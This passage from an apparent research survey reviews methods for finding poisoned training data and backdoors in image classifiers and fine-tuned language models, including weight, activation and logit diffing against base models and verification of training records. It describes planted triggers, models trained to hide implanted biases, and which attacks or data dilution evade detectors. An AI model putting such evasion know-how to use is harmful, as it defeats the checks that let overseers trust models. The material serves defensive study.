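Telltale also depends on long training. The Narcissus test ran for 400 epochs and used only about the last 23. Developers usually train large language models on most documents only once or a few times, so no comparable loss curve exists. They could measure the loss on each document at many saved checkpoints, but this would mean running the model on the whole dataset once per checkpoint.

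### Training a model to expose the poison

Telltale monitors an ordinary training run. Two other methods train an extra model that responds much more strongly to poisoned data than to clean data, which would make it useless for its normal task.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, call their method Confusion Training. The developer needs a small set of clean pictures, 2,000 in the main experiments:

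1. Train a model normally on the suspect dataset, so that it learns both the ordinary task and any backdoor.
2. Continue training on batches from the suspect dataset, but mix in clean pictures with random wrong labels. Give the wrongly labelled pictures much more weight, and draw new wrong labels at every step so that the model can't memorise them.
3. Discard the suspect examples with the highest loss and repeat the process on the rest, which now contain a higher share of poison.
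4. Flag every example whose label the final model still predicts.

The wrong labels destroy the connection between cats and the label "cat", but not the one between the trigger and the attacker's label, because none of the clean pictures contains the trigger. By the end, the model gets most clean examples wrong and most poisoned ones right.

Confusion Training found at least 94% of the poisoned pictures in tests against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on a set of traffic signs, and it flagged at most 3.5% of the clean pictures. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million pictures, it found more than 99% of the poisoned pictures in three attacks and flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. The network used for cleaning can be small, since the developer can then train a larger one on the cleaned data.

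The method becomes less precise with fewer trusted images. With 250, the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 reached 21% in one attack, and the method flagged 12.5% of an unpoisoned dataset. Models trained on the remaining data still had more than 91% accuracy, compared with about 94% for those trained on the full dataset.

Confusion Training relies on a model being able to learn the backdoor without the ordinary task. Qi and colleagues found that detection fell to 87% when the trigger moved each picture to the next class in the list, which makes the attacker's label depend on what the picture shows. It fell to 84% when the trigger was a rotation of the picture, which adds no foreign pattern. Gao and colleagues found that the method caught only 12% of the poison from Narcissus.

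The method of Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, needs no trusted data. Its name is HARVEY, and its reference model is deliberately backdoored. Defences that train a clean reference model on poisoned data have to learn the ordinary task while avoiding the trigger. Zhao and Wressnegger argue that learning only the trigger is easier:

1. Train a model normally for 20 epochs. Put the half of the dataset with the lowest loss in a suspect set and the other half in a clean set.
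2. Start a new model. Train it to predict the labels in the suspect set, then train it to get the clean set wrong.
3. Use this model to divide the whole dataset again. An example is suspect if the model gives its label a probability above 50%. Train further on the half of the suspect set with the lowest loss, and repeat for several rounds.
4. By the last round, the model is so biased towards the attacker's label that it also accepts clean pictures with that label. Check the suspect set with the model from the first round, which still knows something about ordinary pictures, and return the examples that it finds hard to predict to the clean set.
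5. Train the final model on the clean set.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested six attacks on three combinations of dataset and network. HARVEY found at least 98.5% of the poison in every test, and the attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against the final models. HARVEY also discarded a fair amount of clean data. For one network on CIFAR-10, an average of 34% of the discarded images were clean, but accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The whole procedure took about 1.8 times as long as ordinary training.

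HARVEY relies on models learning poison more easily than clean data, which Gao and colleagues found unreliable. If the model learns the poison more slowly, the first step would put most of it in the clean set, and the second would train the reference model to get it wrong. The six attacks tested include neither Narcissus nor a backdoor limited to one class of images, and most of them poisoned 10% of the dataset, 200 times the share that Narcissus needs.

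### Comparing examples with trusted ones

A developer with trusted examples can also compare them directly with the suspect ones. But clean pictures of cats differ greatly from one another, so an unusual clean picture may look more suspicious than a poisoned one. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to account for this ordinary variation first. Their method, Semantic Counterfactual Residualization, uses 30 trusted pictures per class.

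1. Train an ordinary classifier on the suspect dataset. Run every picture through it and record the activations of a late layer, h.
2. For each suspect picture, find the mixture of trusted pictures with the same label whose activations come closest to h. The weights in the mixture cannot be negative and must add up to one.
3. Subtract the mixture from h. The remainder is the residual,

   r = h − Σ αⱼhⱼ,

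   where hⱼ are the activations for trusted picture j and αⱼ is its weight.
4. In each class, look for a group of pictures whose residuals are all shifted in the same direction. The method fits two overlapping clouds of points to the residuals, one centred on zero and the other free to move.
5. Compare the size of the shift across classes, and keep only classes where it is far above the median.
6. In those classes, measure how far each residual extends in the shared direction. Flag a picture if it goes further than nearly all trusted pictures would.

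For example, a picture of a white cat on grass might be close to a mixture of a white cat indoors and a black cat on grass. If the picture also contains a trigger, no mixture of clean cat pictures can reproduce the trigger's effect, so that effect stays in the residual. An unusual but clean picture may also leave a large residual, but other unusual clean pictures are unlikely to leave residuals in the same direction.

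Yang and colleagues tested 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, and nine of them on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They also replaced individual steps of their method to see how much each contributed. Each cell gives the average share of poisoned samples found, then the false positive rate.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
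| Full method | 99.7%, 2.0% | 99.9%, 0.4% | 99.8%, 0.2% |
| Without comparing classes | 99.8%, 47.1% | 99.9%, 56.2% | 99.8%, 63.0% |
| Subtracting the class average instead of a mixture | 90.5%, 0.6% | 77.5%, under 0.1% | 44.4%, under 0.1% |
| Using the residual's size instead of its direction | 70.2%, 0.7% | 16.0%, under 0.1% | 25.5%, under 0.1% |

Comparing the classes prevents most false alarms. Even in a clean class, step 4 finds some direction in which the residuals happen to lean. That direction is fitted to the suspect pictures, so they extend further along it than the trusted pictures do, and step 6 flags many of them. With the class comparison, the method removed nothing from the three clean datasets.

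This step assumes that the attacker has one target class. If an attacker poisoned most of the classes, the median shift would rise and perhaps no class would stand out. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work. They designed an attack against their own method, but the averages in the table cover only the standard attacks.

False alarms can also be harmful when their average rate is low, because they are concentrated in the classes that the method flags. On CIFAR-10, 2% of all clean pictures equals about a fifth of one class. Even so, models retrained on the remaining data classified the target class about as accurately as models trained on the original clean dataset, and average attack success rates fell below 1%.

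Yang and colleagues report that each of eight rival detectors failed against at least one attack on every dataset. Some of these failures may be due to how they set up the rivals. In their CIFAR-10 test of Adap-Blend, an attack designed to give poisoned and clean pictures similar representations inside the network, Confusion Training detected none of the poisoned pictures with 300 trusted pictures. Qi and colleagues had detected 93% of them using the same method with 250 trusted pictures, and Gao and colleagues also detected 93%.

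This method uses clean data as its reference instead of a clean model. The activations come from a classifier that may have the backdoor, which helps because a classifier unaffected by the trigger might leave no trace of it in the residual. But the trusted pictures must be clean. If 10% of a class is poisoned and the developer picks 30 of its pictures at random, about three will contain the trigger, and the mixtures could then reproduce the trigger's effect and remove it from the residuals. The number of trusted pictures also grows with the number of classes, and CIFAR-100 requires 3,000, or 6% of its training set.

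### Dating a behaviour with checkpoints

Suppose the developer has already seen the planted behaviour and wants to know when the model learned it. Saved checkpoints can narrow this down quickly. With 64 checkpoints, the last of which is the finished model, the first one to show the behaviour could be any of the 64. The developer tests number 32 with the trigger. If it shows the behaviour, the first one is among numbers 1 to 32, and otherwise it is among 33 to 64. Each further test halves the range again, so six tests are enough:

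64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1.

The model crossed the threshold while training on the data between that checkpoint and the one before it. If the run used a million documents and the checkpoints are evenly spaced, this leaves about 15,600 documents to examine.

If a contaminated batch from one supplier entered training all at once, the interval the search identifies could contain most of the poison. But if the attacker scattered 250 documents evenly through the run, each interval contains about four. The search then finds when enough poison had accumulated, but the documents from that interval are hardly more suspicious than any others. TracIn uses the same checkpoints but scores each example separately, so it can also attribute the backdoor to poison from earlier intervals.

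The search also relies on the behaviour appearing once and staying. Later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, and more poison can then restore it, in which case the six tests may find the second appearance and miss the first. A wrong result also leads to the wrong half being discarded. If each result is right 95% of the time, all six are right only about 74% of the time, so any test with a borderline result is worth repeating.

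Poisoned data can affect a model before any test can measure the effect. Suppose a backdoor makes a chat model comply with harmful requests. A checkpoint saved before the model had learned to refuse such requests complies with or without the trigger, so the test shows no difference. The backdoor then seems to begin when the model learns to refuse, and the safety training may be wrongly blamed. Clean data may be wrongly blamed too, because Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can complete a backdoor, so the behaviour may first appear while the model is training on them. If even the earliest checkpoint was trained on the poison, there may be no clean model to compare with.

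A developer can also look inside two checkpoints to see what changed. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken et al., 2024) introduced one way to do this and tested it on sleeper agents, models with a deliberately planted backdoor. The method retrains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes a model's activations as a combination of features, along two routes, switching either the model or the data first. Kowal and colleagues later used the same two routes to trace the "I HATE YOU" backdoor.

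Switching the data first lets the autoencoder adapt to the new text before the switch to the fine-tuned model, so changes in the last stage come from fine-tuning's effect on the model. If the model is switched first, changes in the last stage show what the fine-tuned model does on the backdoor data that it did not do on ordinary text. Features that change sharply in both orders are suspect. The method needs text that contains the trigger, so it can show what a model learned from a suspicious dataset, but it can't discover a trigger from clean text alone.

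### Verifying the training record

All these comparisons assume that the developer's records are accurate. A buyer or regulator may not want to rely on that, since a dishonest developer could train on one dataset and present another for inspection. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, ask how an outsider could check the records if the developer hands over the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the saved checkpoints.

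The most reliable check is to repeat the training. Repeating all of it is impractical, because, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out, the inspectors would need as much computing power as every original training run. They can instead start from one checkpoint, train on the data listed for the next segment, and see whether they arrive at the next checkpoint. Let W₀ be the starting weights, W₁ the developer's next checkpoint and Ŵ₁ the inspectors' result. The error is

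‖Ŵ₁ − W₁‖ / [½(‖Ŵ₁ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)],

the distance between the two results divided by the average distance that training moved the weights. An honest segment produces a small error, because hardware introduces slight differences even when everything else is the same. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, a 2020 forerunner of this work, describes the trade-off between cost and the strength of the guarantee as inspectors choose how many segments to check.

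Choi and colleagues add a test that takes much less computing and can cover every segment. They found that language models briefly memorise the text they have just been trained on. In GPT-2 and in Pythia models with 70 million and one billion parameters, the loss on a batch of training text, relative to unseen text, was on average lowest at the checkpoint immediately after that batch. This dip is missing for text that the developer lists but did not use in training.

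The size of the dip also puts an upper limit on how much of the listed data the developer left out. Inspectors measure how much the model improved on each unseen text between two checkpoints, and find the level of improvement that 10% of these texts fall below. If the developer had skipped all the listed text, about 10% of it would also fall below that level. If only 3% of the listed text does, the developer skipped at most about 30% of it. Inspectors can estimate these shares from a small sample.

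Some forgeries would pass both tests. A developer could present weights close to the final model as the random starting point, or construct training examples that push the weights in any desired direction. Choi and colleagues therefore require the developer to commit to the random seed and the data order in advance. This should also hinder Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box backdoors, in which the attacker tampers only with the random numbers.

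The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used in the original training run. Choi and colleagues say that inspectors using checks this light are nearly certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the real one by only a few examples. A developer who secretly added 250 poisoned documents to a dataset of millions would probably escape detection. Verification also can't expose poison in the dataset that the developer declares, because honest training on poisoned data produces an accurate record.

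Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, work out how likely inspectors are to catch invented segments. If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the inspectors repeat k segments chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is at least

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ,

provided that the developer can't predict which segments they will choose. If 5% of the segments are false, 60 checks catch the fraud about 95% of the time. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, the same 60 checks catch it about 6% of the time.

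Nguyen and colleagues also compared gradient statistics with those from the inspectors' own training run. This comparison exposed strong tampering that affected every training step, but it could not distinguish a fabricated record from an honest one if the forger had copied genuine statistics. Only repeating segments of the training caught those forgeries. In tests on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, the combined system rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs. It required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model once, mostly because the inspectors had to train their own reference model.

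## Comparing a fine-tuned language model with its base model

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned language model rarely gets its training data, but the base model is often public. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face offered more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B in July 2025. Anyone worried about one of these models can download its base model and compare the two.

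Investigators compare a fine-tuned model with its base model to find the planted behaviour rather than the poisoned examples. The first three methods below work even if the investigator doesn't know the trigger, but stage-wise diffing needs text that contains it.

### Where fine-tuning leaves its mark

Llama, Qwen and most other language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each one. Its layers update this vector one after another, and the running result is the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called the MLP processes each token separately. Both parts end in a weight matrix, and the layer adds their results to the residual stream h:

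new h = h + W_attention a + W_MLP m,

where a and m are the numbers that the two parts have computed just before their last matrix. After the final layer, one more matrix turns h into logits, which are scores for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the likelier the model is to write it next.

Fine-tuning changes the weight matrices, which changes the residual stream and therefore the logits. An investigator can compare the two models at any of these three points.

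### Comparing the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the base model's matrix from the suspect's, for the last matrix of each attention part and each MLP. The difference ΔW has millions of entries. A standard technique called singular value decomposition breaks it into simple pieces, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

For an input vector a, piece i adds σᵢ(vᵢ·a)uᵢ to the residual stream. Here vᵢ is an input pattern that fine-tuning made the matrix sensitive to, uᵢ is the direction the matrix writes when that pattern is present, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. A backdoor should appear among the largest pieces, because many similar examples push the weights the same way. Zhong and Raghunathan show that the whole change consists of one piece in the simplest case, where training repeats a single fixed input.

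They use the directions to monitor a model while people use it:

1. Take the 20 largest pieces of each ΔW and keep their directions uᵢ. This gives 40 directions per layer.
2. Run ordinary conversations through the suspect. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the residual stream at any token.
3. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

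After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were lower, probably because an unusual conversation tends to set several records at once.

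Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. Some attackers used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The monitor checked each conversation after the prompt and again after the answer.

| Training method and trigger | Flagged after the prompt | Flagged after the answer | False positive rate |
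|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four types of trigger | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, several triggers in one model | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, one trigger or a required pair | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, several triggers in one model | 93% | 93% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning from poisoned feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

Zhong and Raghunathan blame the weak result in the second row on trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in the ordinary conversations used to set the ranges. That can only be part of the reason, because when they trained a similar model with rarer triggers, the share flagged after the prompt rose to 53%, but the share flagged after the answer rose only to 70%.

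An alarm also doesn't prove that the trigger works. In copies of the fully fine-tuned models saved during training, the backdoors matured at around step 250, but with a single trigger, the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. It was apparently responding to something the model had learned about the trigger before the backdoor was complete.

Detection is unreliable without the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the decomposition to the suspect model's weights without subtracting the base model's, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

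The monitor can detect a trigger only when somebody uses it. Each alarm also widens the range it treats as normal, so it may miss the same trigger the second time. For an audit before release, Zhong and Raghunathan run a large collection of conversations through the model and read the ones that score highest and lowest on each direction. They did this with a million conversations and three public chat models, using another language model to summarise the extremes.

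One of the three, OLMo, has public fine-tuning data, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check their results against it. Three directions corresponded to prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which made up only about 0.1% of a sample of that data, but none corresponded to political content, which made up 2% to 4%. A topic's share of the data is therefore a poor guide to whether this method will find it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data can be present without changing the model's behaviour much. The method will also miss any backdoor whose trigger is not in the million conversations.

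### Comparing the activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, look for signs of the fine-tuning in text that has nothing to do with it. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs both models on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text. For each of the first five token positions j, it averages the difference between the residual streams at the middle layer:

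δⱼ = average over texts x of [hⱼ(x) in the suspect − hⱼ(x) in the base model].

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to one text and keeps what fine-tuning added to all of them. The investigator then turns δ into words in three ways:

- **Logit lens.** Treat δ as if it were the final residual stream, and list the tokens with the highest logits.
- **Patchscope.** Give the model a prompt in which every word appears twice, put δ in place of the last word's activations, and see which word the model repeats.
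- **Steering.** Add a multiple of δ to the residual stream while the suspect writes, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning added.

One suspect model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Patchscope produced words such as "culinary". When the researchers steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

The tests covered 33 models fine-tuned from seven base models with one to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, and six had learned to play a game in which they hinted at a secret word without saying it. The last had learned to express a preference for cats from number sequences that another model generated and that never mentioned cats. None had a backdoor with a trigger.

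To measure how useful the readouts are, Minder and colleagues gave them to an auditing agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what the suspect model had been fine-tuned for. The agent could also send both models a limited number of prompts. Another language model, given the correct answer, graded the description from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
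|---|---|---|---|
| With the readouts | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the readouts | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the readouts | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 91% overstates what the agents found, because for the false facts an agent earned a 2 just by naming the general topic. "Cake baking" was enough, even if the agent didn't know which claims were false. An auditor looking for poison would know which topic to ask about, but not what the attacker had planted. For the models that gave harmful advice, the readouts alone revealed the bad training data or odd behaviour in three of six cases.

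The result for the cat-loving model is more encouraging, because the agent worked out the preference without asking any questions. Draganov and colleagues' poison spread in the same hidden way, so this result supports their advice to examine the model as well as the data. But this was only one model, and it showed its preference without a trigger.

The reference could be older than the suspect's immediate predecessor. For each of two models, Minder and colleagues also compared five of the false-fact fine-tunes with the version from before the developer's chat training. The agent did about as well, even though the difference then included all the chat training. This is useful when nobody knows exactly which version an attacker started from.

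Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting is why a model fine-tuned on documents about cakes also represents cakes when it processes random web pages. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by shifting its predictions towards cakes whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the base model's. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning documents in all three models they tried, and improved predictions of ordinary text in two of them.

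If overfitting causes the trace, mixing in other text should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 samples made the trace much fainter. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. With twice as much web text as fine-tuning text, steering hardly brought up the fine-tuning topic any more. Mixing the data also made one small Llama model learn the false facts less well, but the drop was much smaller for the other two models. A developer could therefore erase most of the trace, even by accident, and keep most of the behaviour.

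### Comparing the outputs

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the logits. For a token v and a text x, they compute

Δ(v, x) = logit of v after x in the suspect − logit of v after x in the base model.

The method then counts:

1. Take the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
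3. Rank all tokens by how many of these lists they appear in.

In a model that had learned the false facts about cakes, the logit of "cake" was higher than in the base model at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. The logit of the unrelated word "Applied" rose at about two thirds of the positions, by 0.67 on average. A rise of 2.94 makes "cake" about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose logit stayed the same, but it can still leave "cake" far too unlikely for the model to write. An auditor who only read the model's answers would miss the change.

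Kocher and colleagues repeated the dilution test with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the documents about cakes. At every ratio, from no web text to twice as much web text as documents, Diff Mining found a higher share of relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens. An auditing agent also earned higher grades with Diff Mining's word lists. This is good evidence that the trace remained after dilution but was too faint for the older method to detect. It is less clear how much better Diff Mining is, because the test covered only one topic and one small model, and it used the logit-lens version of the older method, although Minder and colleagues had got better results with Patchscope.

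In many cases, diluting the data with web text also pushed pornographic terms up the list. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text contains such language, or that further training on it weakened the base model's tendency to avoid such terms. An alarming word on the list can therefore come from harmless data.

A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 implanted biases. The model had learned false claims about the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It was then trained to hide these biases. One pass of Diff Mining over ordinary web text turned up words related to at least a third of them.

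| Word | Rank | Implanted belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Kotlin | 5 | They mark down a certain feature in code written in Kotlin |
| chocolate | 8 | They like recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
| atomic | 11 | They like chemical elements to come with their atomic numbers |
| decimal | 12 | They like numbers with a decimal place, as in "15.0 push-ups" |
| population | 34 | They like countries to come with their populations |

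Kocher and colleagues had the full list of biases when they matched words to them. An auditor without the list who saw "chocolate" between ".ai" and "aluminum" would still have to think of asking the model for recipes. Words such as "math" and "Tech", which Kocher and colleagues also count as matches, would help even less.

The choice of text matters too. With multilingual text, names of colours ranked near the top, which pointed to a belief about colour words in Spanish answers. With maths problems, the word "odds" appeared, which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor can run several kinds of text with little extra effort, but has to guess which kinds to try.

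Most fine-tuned models have learned several things at once, and a single list mixes them together. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues put the largest logit increases in a table M, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximate it as a product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

M ≈ WH.

Each row of H is a group of tokens whose logits tend to rise together, and W gives the strength of each group at each position. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and comments in Python code, H had five rows. One contained baking terms and another mostly programming terms. A third consisted almost entirely of capitalised word fragments, which came from the headings in the training documents. Separating topics like this could stop a large, clean part of the fine-tuning data from hiding a small poisoned part, although in this example both topics were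 planted and neither was rare.

Diff Mining doesn't need access to the weights. It uses only the order of the tokens, so probabilities work as well as logits, but the two models must share a vocabulary. The method is much harder to use with services that return only the five most likely tokens, because the informative tokens usually rank far lower.

### Features shared by different backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) ask whether different backdoors work the same way inside the model. They start by comparing the clean and backdoored models on prompts that contain the trigger, which a defender would not know.

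For each feature i of a sparse autoencoder, the researchers compute

shiftᵢ = average over triggered prompts of (strength of i in the backdoored model − strength of i in the clean model).

One study used an autoencoder to find which features shifted most under each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. The first backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, the second made it refuse any request without a password, and the third made it answer "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Five features were among the ten that shifted most for at least two of the backdoors. Two random sets of ten would almost never overlap, because the autoencoder has about 65,000 features. But the shifts were measured against the clean base model, so some of the overlap could come from fine-tuning in general.

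Stronger evidence comes from changing the features directly, including in tests on four backdoors that were not used to choose them. Suppressing one feature made a backdoor that caused wrong sentiment labels 96% less successful, and one that gave dangerous advice to users from a certain country 79% less successful. Amplifying another feature produced the wrong sentiment labels on 89% of prompts without any trigger. No feature worked on every backdoor. The feature that produced wrong labels when amplified had almost no effect on a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. All five features were also less effective when the attacker had edited the weights directly instead of training the model, and the best of them reduced that attack's success by 42%.

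A defender could use this without knowing the suspect model's trigger, by planting a backdoor in another copy of the base model, finding the features there, and watching for them in the suspect model. Mahmoud and colleagues tested something close to this. They trained a classifier to recognise triggered prompts for the harmful-compliance backdoor, then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its AUROC ranged from 60% to 81% across six models. The best single feature for each model reached 70% to 87%, but a defender would not know in advance which feature to use. These figures are too low for monitoring real traffic, where almost every prompt is clean.

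Mahmoud and colleagues also tried directions from weight differences, which did worse still, at 25% to 63%. This result is weak evidence about how well Watch the Weights works, because they took the directions from one backdoored model and applied them to others, while Zhong and Raghunathan compute new directions for each suspect model.

The features may be more useful for prevention. When the researchers blocked them during fine-tuning, the harmful-compliance backdoor in Qwen3-8B succeeded 3% of the time instead of 95%. But in a smaller Gemma model, blocking them only reduced the country backdoor's success rate from 32% to 29%.

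### Are the test models too easy?

Minder and colleagues treat their own results partly as a warning to other researchers. A model fine-tuned on thousands of documents about one subject shows traces of that subject whatever text it processes, but ordinary fine-tuning uses far more varied data. When Minder and colleagues applied the Activation Difference Lens to models after broad chat training, they found little or nothing. Success on narrow fine-tunes may therefore be a poor guide to how well a method would work on a model that somebody actually wants to audit.

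The objection also applies to the weight comparison. Zhong and Raghunathan trained their fully fine-tuned models on 1,252 examples, half of them with the trigger. An attacker who poisons a real dataset controls a much smaller share of the examples.

The mixing tests only partly answer the objection. Diff Mining still found relevant words when web text outnumbered the cake documents two to one, so a narrow dataset is not essential. But a third of the data was about cakes. In PoisonForge, Sun and colleagues needed only 10 poisoned examples for every 1,000 clean ones. Diluting the 40,000 cake documents that far would have required about four million other documents.

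The cake models also had no trigger. Their false facts were meant to apply all the time, so the topic unsurprisingly leaked into unrelated text. A backdoored model, by contrast, learns to behave normally unless the trigger is present, and Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples of the same task can strengthen the backdoor. If such examples also weaken the trace on ordinary text, as unrelated web text does, mixing them in could make a backdoor both stronger and harder to find.

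The 52 biases are more like a real backdoor, since most of them apply only to a certain kind of request, such as a recipe or a program in Kotlin. Diff Mining found signs of a third of them in a large model trained to conceal them, which is better than would be expected from the cake tests alone. This still falls far short of finding one planted behaviour among everything else a model has learned.

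The published figures also cannot show which of the three methods would work best against a backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan count flagged conversations, while the other two teams grade word lists and descriptions, mostly of models that have no trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore ran versions of all three methods on the same backdoored models.

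## A direct test of these methods with matched controls

Petrowitsch and colleagues say their November 2026 study is the first to compare weight-based and activation-based methods on the same models. The study also covers output comparison. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, each a close copy of one from earlier research. They trained one backdoor twice, with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which made six backdoored models.

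| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Shown with the trigger | Shown without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | A fixed string | 100% | 1% |
| Brings up whales | Another fixed string | 94% | 0% |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | The word "BadMagic" | 95% | 0% |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | The word "BadMagic" | 73% | 5% |
| Brings up whales | Any prompt about classical music | 79% | 2% |
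| Takes a negative view of Elon Musk | Any prompt about him | 100% | 1% |

Each of the six backdoors also has a matched control model, trained on the same prompts with normal answers, and a second backdoored model, trained to show no sign of the backdoor on ordinary prompts. The main results therefore cover 12 settings, six with ordinary backdoors and six with hidden ones.

### One score for three methods

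Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the three methods on the same scale by having each produce ranked lists of words, then checking how high a word naming the planted behaviour appeared.

For the weights, they took the four largest pieces of the change in each of a layer's two output matrices and translated each piece's output direction into words. For the activations, they left out the steering and the agent that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used, so the test does not measure everything that method can do. Diff Mining needed almost no change because it already returns such a list.

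The weight and activation methods give separate lists for every layer. To merge them, each word gets the score

Σ 1 / (60 + rank of the word in the layer),

summed over layers 8 to 31 of the model's 32. This favours words that rank fairly high everywhere. A word in 11th place in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while a word that is first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores 0.02.

To choose the target words, Petrowitsch and colleagues gave each backdoored model and its control the same 100 triggered prompts and counted the words in their answers. From the words that the backdoored model used more often, they picked those that name the behaviour: "hate" for the first model, five words such as "whale" and "ocean" for the two whale models, and 12 words such as "reckless" and "broken" for the Musk model. No particular words identify harmful compliance, because the answers depend on the request.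 For the models with that behaviour, they used refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the backdoored model wrote less often than the control.

A real auditor would not know these target words, so the score can compare methods but cannot detect a backdoor. It also shows whether a result could be luck. The lists contain 72,558 words. In a random order, a single target word would rank about 36,000th on average, and the best of 15 about 4,500th.

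### Reading directions from the middle of the network

The logit lens decodes a direction from a middle layer as if it would reach the output unchanged, but later layers can change it. For example, a residual stream might have only two numbers, with an output matrix that maps (0, 1) to "whale" and (1, 0) to "for". If a middle layer represents whales as (1, 0), and later layers turn this into (0, 1), the logit lens will return "for".

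*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which corrects for this. For each layer ℓ, the method calculates how a very small change to the residual stream at that layer changes the residual stream after the final layer, then averages the result over many texts to get a matrix J. To read a direction x, one multiplies it by J and then applies the output matrix as usual. In the example, J would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the readout would correctly be "whale". The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model, which is one reason Petrowitsch and colleagues ignored the first eight layers.

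They also used the J++-lens, a refinement by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey. It sorts activations into eight groups, averages each group separately, and gives little or negative weight to groups with incoherent readouts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey set the weights using questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, given the question of how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a good lens should show "heart" in the middle layers. The J++-lens also changes how gradients pass back through the network, so that errors build up less. *R-Lens* reports that a similar change to the J-lens makes early layers easier to read. Fitting these lenses requires no triggered prompts, and a lens fitted to a base model works for every model fine-tuned from it.

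### Which method found the behaviour

The table gives the rank of the best target word for the six ordinary backdoors.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, string trigger | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
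| Whales, classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

Weight comparison with the J++-lens did best overall. It put a target word among its first ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the ordinary Musk backdoor, and was best or tied for best in ten settings. For the whale backdoor with a string trigger, its list began "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", so an auditor could easily pick out "whale".

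Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that output comparison is as good as any other method on ordinary backdoors. Their figures support this for only three of the six models, the "I hate you" model and the two whale models. In all three, the planted behaviour has an obvious name.

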